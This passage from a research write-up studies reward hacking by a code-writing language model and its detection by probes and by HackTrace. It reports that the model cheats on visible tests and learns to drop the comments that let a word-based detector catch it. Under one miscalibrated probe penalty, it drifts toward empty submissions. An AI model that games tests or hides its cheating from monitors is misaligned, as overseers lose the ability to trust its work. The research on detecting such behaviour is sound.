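| Self-report probe | 0.993 |
| HackTrace with features of the files | 0.997 |

The probes did far better than the model's ordinary verdict, partly because they were trained on labelled examples. The differences among the best detectors are small enough that label errors could explain them.

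#### From detector to penalty

Jiang and colleagues then trained the model with the reward R − λψ. R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score for cheating, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model couldn't change the tests in this experiment. HackTrace used only activations.

The table gives results on new problems with λ = 10. The early labels missed some shortcuts that the researchers later added to the complete labels. "Cheating" is the share of passing programs that cheat, and "honest" is the share of all attempts that pass honestly.

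| Penalty | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Honest, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 260–360 | Honest, steps 260–360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 8.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| HackTrace, early labels | 4.7% | 28.7% | 0.6% | 24.3% |
| Self-report, early labels | 3.8% | 26.7% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| HackTrace, complete labels | 1.5% | 30.8% | 0.8% | 19.9% |
| Self-report, complete labels | 3.9% | 32.8% | 0.5% | 26.2% |

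All four penalties nearly eliminated cheating, but with the self-report probe trained on early labels, honest solutions also became rare. The probe had begun to score honest programs higher for cheating. With λ at 2, its average cheating score for honest passing programs was about 0.16 in steps 61 to 120, 0.30 in continued training up to step 240, and 0.37 by step 360. HackTrace's score for such programs stayed at about 0.01 or below.

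With λ at 10, the average self-report penalty on an honest passing program reached 1.99 in steps 61 to 120, while passing the tests earned 1. The model could therefore get a higher reward by submitting nothing, if the probe gave an empty submission a low score. The share of attempts with no program rose from 41% at step 120 to 74% at step 240 and 90% at step 360. The results varied a lot between training runs, but with HackTrace the average share stayed between 17% and 26%.

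The model trained with the self-report probe that used the complete labels kept its honest solutions, so this isn't a general flaw of such probes. The early labels had marked many attempts as honest when they emptied the test file and submitted no program, so the first probe may have learned to classify empty submissions as honest. OpenAI's confession training avoids this kind of pressure by letting a model keep its task reward after it admits to cheating.

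Small penalties were unreliable. In one version of the training, some visible tests were wrong, so an honest program couldn't pass them. With λ at 0.5, a cheating program that HackTrace scored at 0.88 still received a reward of 0.56, while a failed attempt received about −0.08, so cheating remained the better choice. Of the programs that passed, 81.3% cheated, compared with 52.5% under the self-report penalty. The researchers could not explain why HackTrace did worse here.

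#### When the warning disappears

The detector that most clearly stopped working looked only at the words in the submitted files. Its AUC on the model's passing programs was 0.96 at first but had fallen to 0.14 by step 240. Between steps 121 and 240, 344 of the passing programs in training (46%) cheated, and the detector gave 339 of those 344 a score below 0.5.

Most of these programs no longer contained comments. In the original data, 93% of the cheating programs had named the shortcut in a comment, which made them easy to detect. Training had removed the words that the detector relied on, while much of the cheating continued. HackTrace, which was not used in that training, flagged 96% of the same programs. The exact AUC is uncertain because most of the cheating came from a few training runs, but the failure is the one shown in the last row of the two-move example.

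### Checking which part has changed

To tell whether training improved the actions or only removed the warning, researchers have to judge the actions by a standard that training didn't use. Rodriguez and colleagues used labelled answers. Chua and colleagues used a separate language model to judge replies to attacks, and also tested responses to harmless requests and general ability. Jiang and colleagues used hidden tests and a judge model. Their hidden tests showed that 16% to 17% of attempts produced programs that were both honest and correct under strong penalties, compared with 3% to 6% without a penalty, so many of the "honest" passes in the table were still wrong.

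Researchers also have to retest the evaluator after training. Rodriguez and colleagues did this with labelled answers, and Li and colleagues did the same for their fine-tuning. Grupen and colleagues checked the values from VISA-VIS against solved games. Chua and colleagues looked at how the harm signal responded to several kinds of prompt, but their main results don't include an accuracy score for it.

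Jiang and colleagues needed both of their measures, the AUC and the penalties on honest work. The self-report probe that drove the model towards empty submissions still had an AUC of 0.93 late in training. It correctly ranked cheating above honest work, but its scores for honest work had become too high. RankAlign's verifier had a related problem on trivia. Its scores followed the generator's more closely, but it rejected every correct answer.

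Another check is to use an evaluator that training didn't touch. Jiang and colleagues did this with HackTrace, which flagged the programs that had escaped the word-based detector. Training can affect even a frozen probe, because the probe reads activations from a network that is still changing. The researchers ran 319 finished programs through the original model and 71 trained versions, and compared how activations differed between cheating and honest programs. Where the model wrote the code, this difference was almost the same in the original and trained models, with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. At the self-report question, the similarity was only 0.61, which suggests that training changed the self-report signal more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the figure for code averages over hundreds of tokens and the one for self-report uses a single token.
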